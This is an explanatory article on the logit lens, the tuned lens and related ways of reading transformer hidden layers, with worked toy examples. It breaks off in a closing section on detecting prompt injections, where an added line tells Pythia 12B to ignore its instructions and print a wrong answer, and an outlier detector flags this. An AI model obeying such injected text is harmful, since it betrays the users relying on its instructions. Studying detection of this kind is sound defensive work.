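# The logit lens and parallax displays: reading and showing the hidden layers of transformers

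## How a transformer builds a prediction layer by layer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer is a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers and produces its output from the last one. The logit lens, a technique that dates from 2020, applies the model's own output step to the numbers inside an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of candidate next words for that layer. Researchers later corrected the technique in several ways and built displays for its results. Parallax displays, for example, place the layers at different depths so that they shift by different amounts when the viewpoint moves.

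The logit lens and parallax displays both rely on how a transformer stores its intermediate results. The short prompt "The capital of France is" can illustrate this. The model here is a decoder-only transformer, like GPT-3. The original transformer also had an encoder, a separate stack for the source sentence in translation, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that many modern language models leave it out.

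### From text to vectors

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common English words usually have their own token, so this prompt becomes five tokens: "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may be split into several. Pythia-70m, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026).

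The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix W_E, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The length of a row is the model's width, d. In Pythia-70m the width is 512, so W_E contains about 26 million numbers. These rows don't encode word order. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, adds a second vector to each embedding that depends only on the token's position.

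At this point the model holds five vectors, one per token position. The vector at a given position after layer l is called the hidden state h_l, and h_0 is the initial embedding.

### Attention, MLP and the residual stream

Each layer, or block, has two sub-layers. The first is attention, which consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position i, a head computes a query vector from the hidden state there. It then scores each position from 1 to i by taking the dot product of the query and that position's key vector and dividing by the square root of the head's width. The softmax function, defined below, turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head uses the weights to sum the value vectors from the same positions, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at position i.

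Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. The hidden state at "is" starts with no information about France, so an attention head has to bring it from an earlier position. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, because the model masks out all positions after the current one. The hidden state at "of" is therefore the same whether the next word is "France" or "Peru".

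The second sub-layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by another matrix that restores the original width. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, describes MLPs as often retrieving facts. In the example prompt, attention plausibly carries "France" and "capital" to where the model uses them, and MLPs supply "Paris". Finding the layers and positions where this happens requires measuring each model.

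Neither sub-layer replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

In an ordinary transformer, every layer's hidden state has the same width, d, because each sub-layer's output is added to the hidden state, and two vectors can only be added if they have the same length. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for using a width of 512 throughout their model. The width differs between models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and 126 layers and a width of 16,384 for the 405B version.

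If we write out the update for all layers, h_l equals h_0 plus the outputs of every sub-layer so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. A later layer can remove information from the stream by adding the negative of what an earlier layer added. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this, clearing space for other content. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes from the additive form that the stream preserves information through the layers.

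The layers share limited space in the residual stream. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, according to the same paper, there are a hundred neurons per dimension in the layers below and another hundred in the layers above. The paper also reports that the embedding and unembedding vectors of large models concentrate in a fairly small part of the available space. A middle hidden state can therefore hold a good deal of information that has little direct effect on the score of any vocabulary token.

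Some recent designs widen the residual stream. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) explains that in models with hyper-connections, each position carries several parallel streams, although attention and MLP still take and return vectors of the ordinary width. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that a simple scheme with several branches lowered the training loss of a 25-billion-parameter model by roughly 0.01. Such a model has no single vector per layer and position, so anyone reading it must first decide how to combine the streams. Plain addition is still the usual method, and *GHC* (2026), which proposes a change to the residual connection, calls it the backbone of modern large language models.

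### From the last hidden state to a probability

Before the final step, the model normalises the hidden state to a standard scale. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Apart from the learned scaling, RMSNorm preserves a vector's direction but not its length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13).

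Models also normalise inside every block, but at different points. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the running sum after each addition. GPT-2 and Pythia normalise the input to each sub-layer and leave the sum unnormalised. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes this second arrangement to all modern models, but *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as exceptions that normalise afterwards. The choice affects the scale of any hidden state taken from the middle of a model.

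The unembedding matrix W_U then converts the normalised final state into scores. It has one row per vocabulary token, and the score of "Paris" is the dot product of the "Paris" row with the normalised state. These raw scores are the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only four tokens and logits of 3.85, 0, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Adding 10 to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

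Because W_U is a matrix and the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* to calculate how much each attention head and MLP contributes directly to a token's score, ignoring normalisation. The embedding h_0 makes the simplest contribution. A model with no layers would send it straight to W_U, and Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model could do no better than learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". For the example prompt, it would have to guess from "is" alone, so everything that makes "Paris" the most likely next word has to come from the layers.

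The model performs the final step at all five positions, and position i predicts token i+1. The state at "The" yields a prediction for the second token, the state at "of" a prediction for the fourth, and the state at "is" a prediction for the word that follows the prompt. When the model writes text, it uses only this last prediction. In training, the loss compares every prediction with the actual next token. The earlier predictions also matter for readings, since a list of tokens at "France" normally concerns what follows "France".

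According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream at the first layer encodes little more than the identity of the current token, and by the final layer it encodes the prediction of the next one. A middle state is neither the current token's identity nor the next token's prediction. The usual training loss is computed only from the final output, so it doesn't force a middle state to make sense when multiplied by W_U.

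### Measures for comparing predictions

Applying an output step to a middle layer gives a probability for every token, just as the final layer does, and four measures serve to compare the two. Suppose again a vocabulary of four tokens, with these made-up values at the last position of the prompt:

| Token | Reading at a middle layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.02 |
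| Lyon | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.125 | 0.02 |

The probability of a chosen token is the most direct measure: "Paris" rises from 0.25 to 0.94.

Rank is the token's place when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable. "Paris" moves from rank 2 to rank 1. In Pythia-70m, ranks go from 1 to 50,304. Rank is useful for early layers because a token can climb thousands of places while its probability stays close to zero. However, rank doesn't show the gaps between probabilities, so a token at rank 2 may have a probability of 0.4 or 0.0004.

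Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, whichever tokens it favours:

H(P) = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v)

Entropy falls from 1.75 bits in the middle reading to 0.42 bits in the final output. Lower entropy means a more confident prediction, which can still be wrong. For comparison, four equally likely tokens would give 2 bits, and an even spread over Pythia's whole vocabulary would give 15.6 bits.

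The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log₂ (P(v) / Q(v))

KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree on every token and positive otherwise. With the final output as P and the middle reading as Q, it comes to 1.60 bits. Swapping the two gives 2.51 bits. The swapped sum weights each token by its probability in the middle reading, and most of the result comes from "the", which has probability 0.50 there and 0.02 in the final output. KL divergence is therefore asymmetric, so it is not a distance, which must be the same in both directions. A KL figure means little unless the paper states the order. Barez and colleagues put the model's final output first in the training objective of one corrected lens. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats; 1.60 bits is 1.11 nats.

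### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

All four measures describe what someone can extract from a hidden state, which may not be what the model itself uses. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a set of course notes on interpretability, has the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", for which decoding successive layers gives "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet". The model might use "horn" as a step towards "trumpet". But the rows of W_U for two such similar words may well point in similar directions, in which case a state approaching "trumpet" would also score highly for "horn", even if "horn" played no role in the prediction. The decoded words would be the same either way, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

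A causal test changes a hidden state and checks whether the output changes as the reading predicts. For the example prompt, an experimenter could run the model on "The capital of Italy is", copy the hidden state at "Italy" after some layer, and replace the state at "France" after the same layer with it. If the output then switches from "Paris" to "Rome", the copied state carried information about the country and the later layers used it.

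Researchers call this kind of copying "activation patching." Another causal test removes information. If a direction w in the hidden state seems to encode some property, the experimenter subtracts the part of the state that lies along w and measures how much worse the model does. Barez and colleagues express the drop as a share of the original performance and call it the necessity score. A model that completes 80 of 100 prompts correctly before the removal and 20 after it scores 1 − 20/80 = 0.75.

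Removing information gives clearer evidence when performance drops than when it doesn't. If performance holds up, the model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. A drop can also be misleading, because the subtraction can remove other content that lies along the same direction.

Anyone studying hidden states has to work out how to read a middle layer and how to show many layers at once. A middle layer's vectors have the right width for the unembedding matrix, but applying the matrix to them may not give meaningful predictions. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers, so a prompt of only 100 tokens produces 12,600 hidden states, and a table of layers by tokens would need a cell for each.

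## The logit lens, 2020

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied the unembedding matrix to the middle layers of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Nostalgebraist named the technique the logit lens. The word "lens" was a caution that the technique shows some of the information in a hidden state and may not show the rest.

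### The method

The logit lens needs no training. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, saves the hidden state h_l at one layer and one token position, and puts it through the model's final normalisation, W_U and softmax. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on finding backdoors in fine-tuned models, gives the formula as

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Sorting the tokens by probability gives the reading for that layer and position. At the last layer, the reading is the model's own prediction.

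Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula from the model's real output. If F_k is everything that layer k adds to the stream, the final logits are

W_U norm(h_l + F_(l+1) + F_(l+2) + … + F_L)

The logit lens sets every F in this expression to zero. A reading is therefore the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. The model doesn't calculate this output in normal use, so nostalgebraist's description of it as what GPT-2 "believes" at layer l is an interpretation.

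A three-layer model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens is small enough to work through by hand, without the normalisation. In this example, the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "London" and (−1, −1) for "the". The hidden state at the last position is (0, 1) after layer 1, (1, 1) after layer 2 and (3, 0) after layer 3.

| Layer | Hidden state | Logits: Paris, London, the | Probabilities: Paris, London, the |
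|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, −1 | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, −2 | 0.488, 0.488, 0.024 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3, 0, −3 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 |

"London" leads at first with 0.665, then ties with "Paris" at 0.488, and in the end "Paris" has 0.950.

Barez and colleagues also write the lens without the normalisation, as W_U h_l. Plain RMSNorm wouldn't change the order of the tokens, but it would change their probabilities. The state (3, 0) becomes (1.414, 0), which gives "Paris" 0.768, and (0, 1) becomes (0, 1.414), which gives "London" the same probability. The top token in the table's last reading had a higher probability than the one in the first only because the vector was longer, and normalising removes that difference in length. LayerNorm's mean subtraction and the learned scaling factors change the vector's direction too, so they can reorder the tokens.

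An experimenter can decode the residual stream after a block adds its attention output, or after it has also added its MLP output (the block's output). They can also decode the attention or MLP output alone, before the block adds it. nostalgebraist used block outputs, taken after a layer norm had rescaled them but before it applied its learned scale and shift.

### A forerunner in BERT

A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had done essentially the same thing with BERT in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*. A reader later pointed this out in the comments under *interpreting GPT*. BERT is a transformer whose attention runs in both directions. It is trained to restore masked tokens in sentences, so its output at each position predicts the token at that position rather than the next one.

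Kao and colleagues gave BERT unmasked sentences and passed the hidden states of every layer to the output layer, which had received only final states in training. They then counted how often the decoded token matched the input token. On SST-2, a sentiment analysis dataset, the intermediate layers of most models scored above 80%. Several middle layers of a 12-layer model reproduced the phrase "a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" exactly, while the last layer turned "bittersweet" into "sadseet". BERT-large had much lower accuracy, especially in its earlier layers.

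The same paper reports the effect of duplicating layers without further training. ALBERT, a variant of BERT, uses the same weights in every layer. One version still returned about 80% of the tokens correctly when extended to 50 layers, so each layer evidently changes the state only slightly.

It is unsurprising that a middle layer of BERT still decodes to the input token, because the correct output for an unmasked token is the token itself. GPT-2 predicts the next token, so its representation has to change from the current token to the next one somewhere between the input and the output.

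### Readings from GPT-2

nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, with 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI published that paper in 2020, after it had trained GPT-2, so the model can't have memorised the text. The post follows two consecutive stretches of ten tokens from the middle of the abstract, with all the preceding text available to the model.

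The early readings were mostly wrong but often fit the context. They included "000" after "We train GPT-3", and "enormous" and "massive" after "GPT-3, an". After "aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, where the abstract has "billion". GPT-2's own output was also wrong there. The readings converge on the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

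The readings generally began as nonsense, then became words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, although some positions skipped a phase. The top token alone hides most of the distribution, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the token the model finally chose. By the middle layers, the readings had usually narrowed to far fewer likely candidates, even if the leading ones were still in the wrong order. The KL divergence between each reading and the final output also fell fairly smoothly after the first layer. These results describe individual passages, and the post gives no averages over a larger body of text.

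Two further examples concern repetition. One prompt has a sentence beginning "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and a second beginning "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, but "plasma" ranks poorly until the very last layers. In the other example, a text repeats itself exactly, many times. Even after several rounds, only readings from the upper half of the network follow the repetition.

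The late appearance of "plasma" surprised nostalgebraist, since the repeated words are in the prompt. Later research on induction heads has made it less puzzling. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes these as a circuit of two attention heads. The earlier head records the preceding token at each position, so the state at the first "plasma" includes the information that "say" came before it. At the second "say", the later head finds the position with that record and copies the token there. Until the later head acts, the state at the second "say" may contain nothing about "plasma" for a lens to find. The post doesn't trace which heads did the copying, and this circuit alone wouldn't explain why the word appeared only in the last layers. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern for induction in complex text, with flat distributions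 in the early and middle layers and a clear prediction only in the last few.

### What happens to the input token

The post claimed that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. Readings from the early layers almost never looked like the input tokens. Measured by KL divergence, the distribution after the first layer was already closer to the final output than to the input, and after that jump it approached the output smoothly. nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late layers the output, with a gradual change in the middle.

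Part of the jump follows from GPT-2's design. The model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which is called weight tying. The embedding of "plasma" therefore has a large dot product with the "plasma" row of W_U, and the lens applied to h_0 returns the input token with a probability close to 1. The input token is nearly always a very bad prediction of the next token, so almost any change will bring the reading closer to the final output. GPT-3 and GPT-Neo have separate matrices, according to Nanda's glossary, so the lens applied to h_0 need not return the input token in those models.

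A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that, by KL divergence, a layer can be close to both the input and the output. For example, with only two tokens, let the input be the distribution (0.99, 0.01), the reading after the first layer (0.5, 0.5) and the final output (0.01, 0.99). KL(input‖layer) and KL(final‖layer) are both 0.92 bits, so the layer is equally close to the input and the output by this measure. KL(final‖input) is 6.50 bits, and comparing it only with KL(final‖layer) suggests a leap away from the input and towards the output.

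nostalgebraist then added plots of KL(input‖layer) and of the rank of the input token at every layer. A quick change after the first layer remained, but it was far smaller. KL(input‖layer) never reached 30, while KL(final‖layer) had gone well above 30 at the same point. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, and a rank of 500 is still within the top 1% of the vocabulary. How well a token survived depended on its context: three commas in the same passage followed very different courses. The first "plasma" in the copying example stayed strikingly high.

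This contradicts most of the claim that the input vanishes at once. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them, but admitted that the "G" and "PT" of "GPT" didn't fit, since the model preserved them poorly when they first appeared. Even if the input token's rank were very poor, that wouldn't prove the information is gone, since W_U may give it little weight. Another commenter proposed testing this more directly by training a linear model to recover the input token from each layer.

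### Why the output step works on earlier layers

The lens is not guaranteed to produce sensible words from a middle state. nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the state arbitrarily. A rotation loses no information, so the model could make the same predictions, but the lens would return nonsense. In the toy example, a quarter turn takes (3, 0) to (0, 3). The lens would then give "London" 0.950, even if a later layer reversed the turn and the model output "Paris".

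The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. One is the residual connection. A layer that has learned nothing leaves the state as it is, and content stays encoded in the same directions unless training favors moving it. To make the quarter turn above, a layer would have to add (−3, 3), which is longer than the state itself.

The other reason is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. It penalizes one large change more than many small ones. A single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten weights of 0.1, which have the same sum, add only 0.1 in total. Training should therefore spread a computation over many layers, so that neighbouring layers hold similar states.

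Belrose and colleagues tested the idea of gradual refinement, using an argument that other researchers had first made about image classifiers. They consider the loss that results from applying the output step directly to a hidden state. To a first approximation,

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_l) + Σ F_k · ∇loss(h_(k−1))

where the sum runs over the remaining layers and ∇loss is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An update lowers the loss when it points against the gradient. In Pythia 6.9B, the cosine similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. The values were small, never more than 0.05 in size. But the vectors, which cover all token positions together, have 8.4 million dimensions, and random vectors of that length come much closer to zero: the 5th percentile was −0.0006.

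They also deleted the model's 32 layers one at a time. Only the first was essential, and deleting any other barely affected the predictions. If every layer rotated the model's states, deleting one would do much more damage, because the next layer would receive a state in the wrong orientation. The first layer's importance also fits the jump in GPT-2's readings at that layer.

But residual connections can't be the whole explanation. Kao and colleagues point out that BERT-base and BERT-large both have them, but the output layer decodes one much better than the other. The plain lens also fails on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, which have residual connections too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the residual stream has no built-in basis (a fixed set of directions for encoding content) and that only the last layers have to match W_U. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the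 Output Space* (2026) likewise treats a shared basis as an assumption that often fails. Residual connections make such a basis easy to learn, but training doesn't require one. The post supports the weight-decay explanation with an argument but no experiment. The obvious test would be to compare models trained with and without the penalty.

The position of the normalisation may also matter. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, attributes the lens's success to the use of models that normalise each sub-layer's input but not the stream itself. If a model normalises the running sum after every addition, a middle state hasn't yet had all the rescaling it would undergo before the output. This makes the plain lens harder to justify, and the paper develops an adapted one. The plain lens doesn't always fail in such models, though, since Kao and colleagues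 used it to decode most layers of BERT, which normalises after every addition.

### Readings inside a layer

A block's output doesn't show whether attention or the MLP caused a change. In 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that examined the two separately. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (2023), another forum post, did the same for Meta's Llama 2 7B. It decoded the outputs of attention and the MLP before and after they were added to the residual stream, always with the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix.

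The main example was "The capital of Germany is", read at the last token across layers 0 to 31. The first block gave "nt", as in "isn't", a guess that depends on the word "is" alone. "Metropol" and "grad", both connected with cities, appeared by layer 11, and relevant English words by layer 14. At layer 19 the ideas of "capital" and "Germany" first combined into "Berlin". The probability of "Berlin" rose from under 1% at layer 20 to 96% at layer 24, then fell as "a", "the", "located" and other continuations became more likely. A middle layer can therefore give its top token a higher probability than the model's final output does.

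The author used these readings to decide where to intervene. Adding attention activations from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at layer 14 made the model call the capital of Germany "the city of Paris". The same addition one layer earlier gave only "the most popular city in the world". This is a small causal test that used a few prompts and an intervention strength the author chose by trial.

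The attention output of layer 24 often decoded to countries, whatever the prompt. For "My favorite dish to eat is" it gave national cuisines, and for a sentence about pineapples it gave Hawaii, although the model continued the sentence with eating them fresh or cooking with them. So attention can add content that never reaches the output. The readings don't show how much it adds, because after normalisation a small contribution towards "Hawaii" can decode the same way as a large one.

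### Crediting single components with part of a logit

Direct logit attribution, which Ferrando and colleagues use, measures how much a part of the final state adds to a token's logit. It works for a layer, an attention head or a single MLP neuron. In the toy example, the final state (3, 0) is the sum of the state after layer 1, (0, 1), the update from layer 2, (1, 0), and the update from layer 3, (2, −1). Without normalisation, their dot products with the "Paris" row are 0, 1 and 2, which add up to the final logit of 3. For "London" they are 1, 0 and −1, so layer 3 cancels the contribution from the state after layer 1.

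Nanda's glossary recommends comparing the logits of two plausible answers, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The contributions to "Paris" minus "London" are −1, 1 and 3. Layer 3 therefore matters more to the choice between the two cities than its 2 points for "Paris" suggest.

Normalisation makes it harder to split a logit into contributions from each part of the model. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift are linear steps and cause no difficulty, but dividing by the standard deviation does, because the divisor depends on all the parts together. The usual remedy is to record the divisor from the model's actual run and apply it to every part, so that the contributions add up again. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give a formula that normalises each layer's output separately, so the sum no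 longer matches the final logit. Another approach is to measure a part's direct effect by subtracting that part, normalising what is left, and seeing how far the logit falls.

With RMSNorm, the final "Paris" logit in the toy example is 1.414, and the three calculations give:

| Part of the final state | One shared divisor | Separate divisors | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after layer 1, (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.073 |
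| Update from layer 2, (1, 0) | 0.471 | 1.414 | 0 |
| Update from layer 3, (2, −1) | 0.943 | 1.265 | 0.414 |
| Sum | 1.414 | 2.679 | 0.487 |

Layer 2 gets a third of the credit under the shared divisor, but its direct effect is zero. Removing its update changes the state from (3, 0) to (2, 0), which points the same way and so normalises to the same vector.

The discrepancy is large in real models too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the shared-divisor credit with the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average direct effect. They also fine-tuned a version of the model with fixed constants in place of the divisors. In that version the gap was zero, as expected from the algebra. The change raised the loss only slightly on one test set,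 from 2.79 to 2.88, but it also made the models overconfident.

One likely reason for the overconfidence is a group of neurons in the last MLP that affect the output through LayerNorm's divisor. They raise or lower all logits by about the same amount, which softmax ignores, so direct attribution doesn't show them favouring one token over another. But they can lengthen the state, which increases the divisor and flattens the distribution. Baroni and colleagues held three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average values, one at a time. The loss rose each time in the original model but didn't change in the version without LayerNorm.

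The shared divisor may still be good enough for finding the components that matter most. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) first used the logit lens to estimate the contributions of neurons in one MLP, then recalculated their direct effects with path patching, which replaces a component's output along only one chosen route. The two sets of results differed only in magnitude.

Both methods miss indirect effects. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". According to Nanda's glossary, some heads detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before, others carry that information to the final "to", and a last group then copies the other name. The heads that detect the repetition write to the stream at the second "John" and not at "to", so their direct contribution to the logit of "Mary" is zero, even though the heads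 that copy the name depend on their output.

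## The tuned lens and other corrections, 2021 to 2026

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but fails on several later models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it got little out of GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and tried keeping the model's last layer in the calculation:

W_U norm(h_l + F_L(h_l))

This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which even the extended lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. With BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the problem is different: in more than half of the layers, the top token is often the input token. At the end of "The capital of France is", the lens might return "is" in layer after layer.

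### Bias towards some tokens

A lens is biased if, on average, it gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues average one layer's readings over a whole dataset, do the same with the model's final output, and take the KL divergence between the two averages, with the final output first. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens has a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other.

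Bias is a problem for treating the readings as a belief that the model revises from layer to layer. A rational person who knows they will soon raise their estimate of the chance of rain should raise it now. Suppose a lens gives "the" an average probability of 1% at some layer, but the final output gives it an average of 4%. Anyone who knew this could bet on "the" at the lens's odds and expect to profit, so the sequence of readings doesn't behave like a rational belief.

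A lens can have low bias and still be uninformative. If it always returned the average final distribution, whatever the hidden state, its bias would be zero.

### Representational drift

Layers may also encode the same content in different directions, which is called representational drift. The earlier three-token vocabulary can illustrate this, again without normalisation. The rows of W_U are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "London" and (−1, −1) for "the". The state after a middle layer is (0, 2), and the later layers rotate it 90 degrees clockwise to (2, 0).

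| | State sent to W_U | Logits: Paris, London, the | Probabilities: Paris, London, the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the middle layer | (0, 2) | 0, 2, −2 | 0.117, 0.867, 0.016 |
| Model's final output | (2, 0) | 2, 0, −2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| Middle layer after a linear map | (2, 0) | 2, 0, −2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |

As in the earlier toy example, the logit lens gives "London" although the model outputs "Paris". The linear map in the last row sends (x, y) to (y, −x), the same quarter turn that the later layers make. Applying this map before W_U changes the lens's output to "Paris".

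Adding the constant vector (2, −2) would also correct this reading, but it wouldn't work for other prompts. Suppose the middle state for "The capital of England is" is (−2, 0), which the later layers turn into (0, 2), and the model outputs "London". Adding (2, −2) to the middle state gives (0, −2), and "the" leads with a probability of 0.867. The quarter turn gives (0, 2), which reads as "London". A constant corrects only for what the later layers add regardless of the text.

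Drift in real models is less regular than a rotation. Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B by their covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the hidden state vary together. Two dimensions with extreme values, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. With these removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the layers got further apart. The final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it treats every layer as if it were the final one.

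*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that, in the middle layers of the model it studies, a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. The deep layers were already readable and gained little.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues published the tuned lens in 2023. It places an affine map, which consists of a matrix and a constant vector, in front of the logit lens, and each layer has its own map:

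tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l corrects for drift, and the vector b_l represents what the later layers add on average. The logit lens is the special case in which A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero, and training starts from these values.

The model itself stays frozen during training. It processes a text as usual and produces a final distribution at every position. An optimiser then adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce

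KL(final output ‖ tuned lens reading)

averaged over all positions. The target is the model's own output, right or wrong, rather than the token that really comes next. A map trained on the real next tokens might learn things about language that the model doesn't know.

Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. A server with eight A40 graphics processors can train the maps for a whole model in under an hour. Training a new unembedding matrix for every layer instead would take more computation. In Pythia-70m, each matrix would have about 26 million entries, compared with about 262,000 in A_l. Belrose and colleagues found that these matrices needed many more training steps and often ended up with worse predictions.

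The tuned lens was tested on models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens of text for each. The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss in nats. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth plotted, both for the Pythia models and for GPT-NeoX-20B. In BLOOM 560M, it also did better whether or not both lenses kept the model's last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits, and the tuned lens had much less.

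A map trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a small increase in loss. In Pythia 12B, the increase was larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (a rank correlation of −0.78), as one would expect if the maps mainly correct for drift. Maps also still work after a model is fine-tuned. When maps trained on LLaMA 13B were used on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, loss increased by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text and did not increase significantly on conversations.

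### Causal basis extraction

A trained map might rely on parts of the hidden state that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues checked for this with a method they call causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens. They define the influence of a direction v as

influence(v) = average of KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v erased))

Erasing a direction v means setting the state's component along v to its average over a dataset. Setting it to zero could produce states that never occur in practice, which would exaggerate the damage. The method searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. The experimenters then erase each direction from the running model's hidden states and measure how much the final output changes.

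"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between directions' influence on the tuned lens and on the model at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The paper found no direction that was influential in the lens but not in the model.

They also tested whether the lens reading and the model's output respond in the same way to changes in the hidden state. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's component along them with the one from another, randomly chosen text. The reading and the final output shifted more similarly at later layers. At every layer, the tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens did.

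The lens evidently draws on information that the model uses, but it may still mislabel that information. Suppose a middle state encodes "Mars", and later layers use it to answer "red". A lens that outputs "red" at that middle layer must rely on the Mars direction, so erasing that direction would disturb both the lens and the model. The lens would pass the test even though the middle state doesn't encode "red".

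### Detecting prompt injections

In a prompt injection, someone adds text to a model's input that tells it to disregard its instructions. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added line telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log probability of each answer at every layer, then used an outlier detector fitted only on normal prompts to score how unusual these values were.

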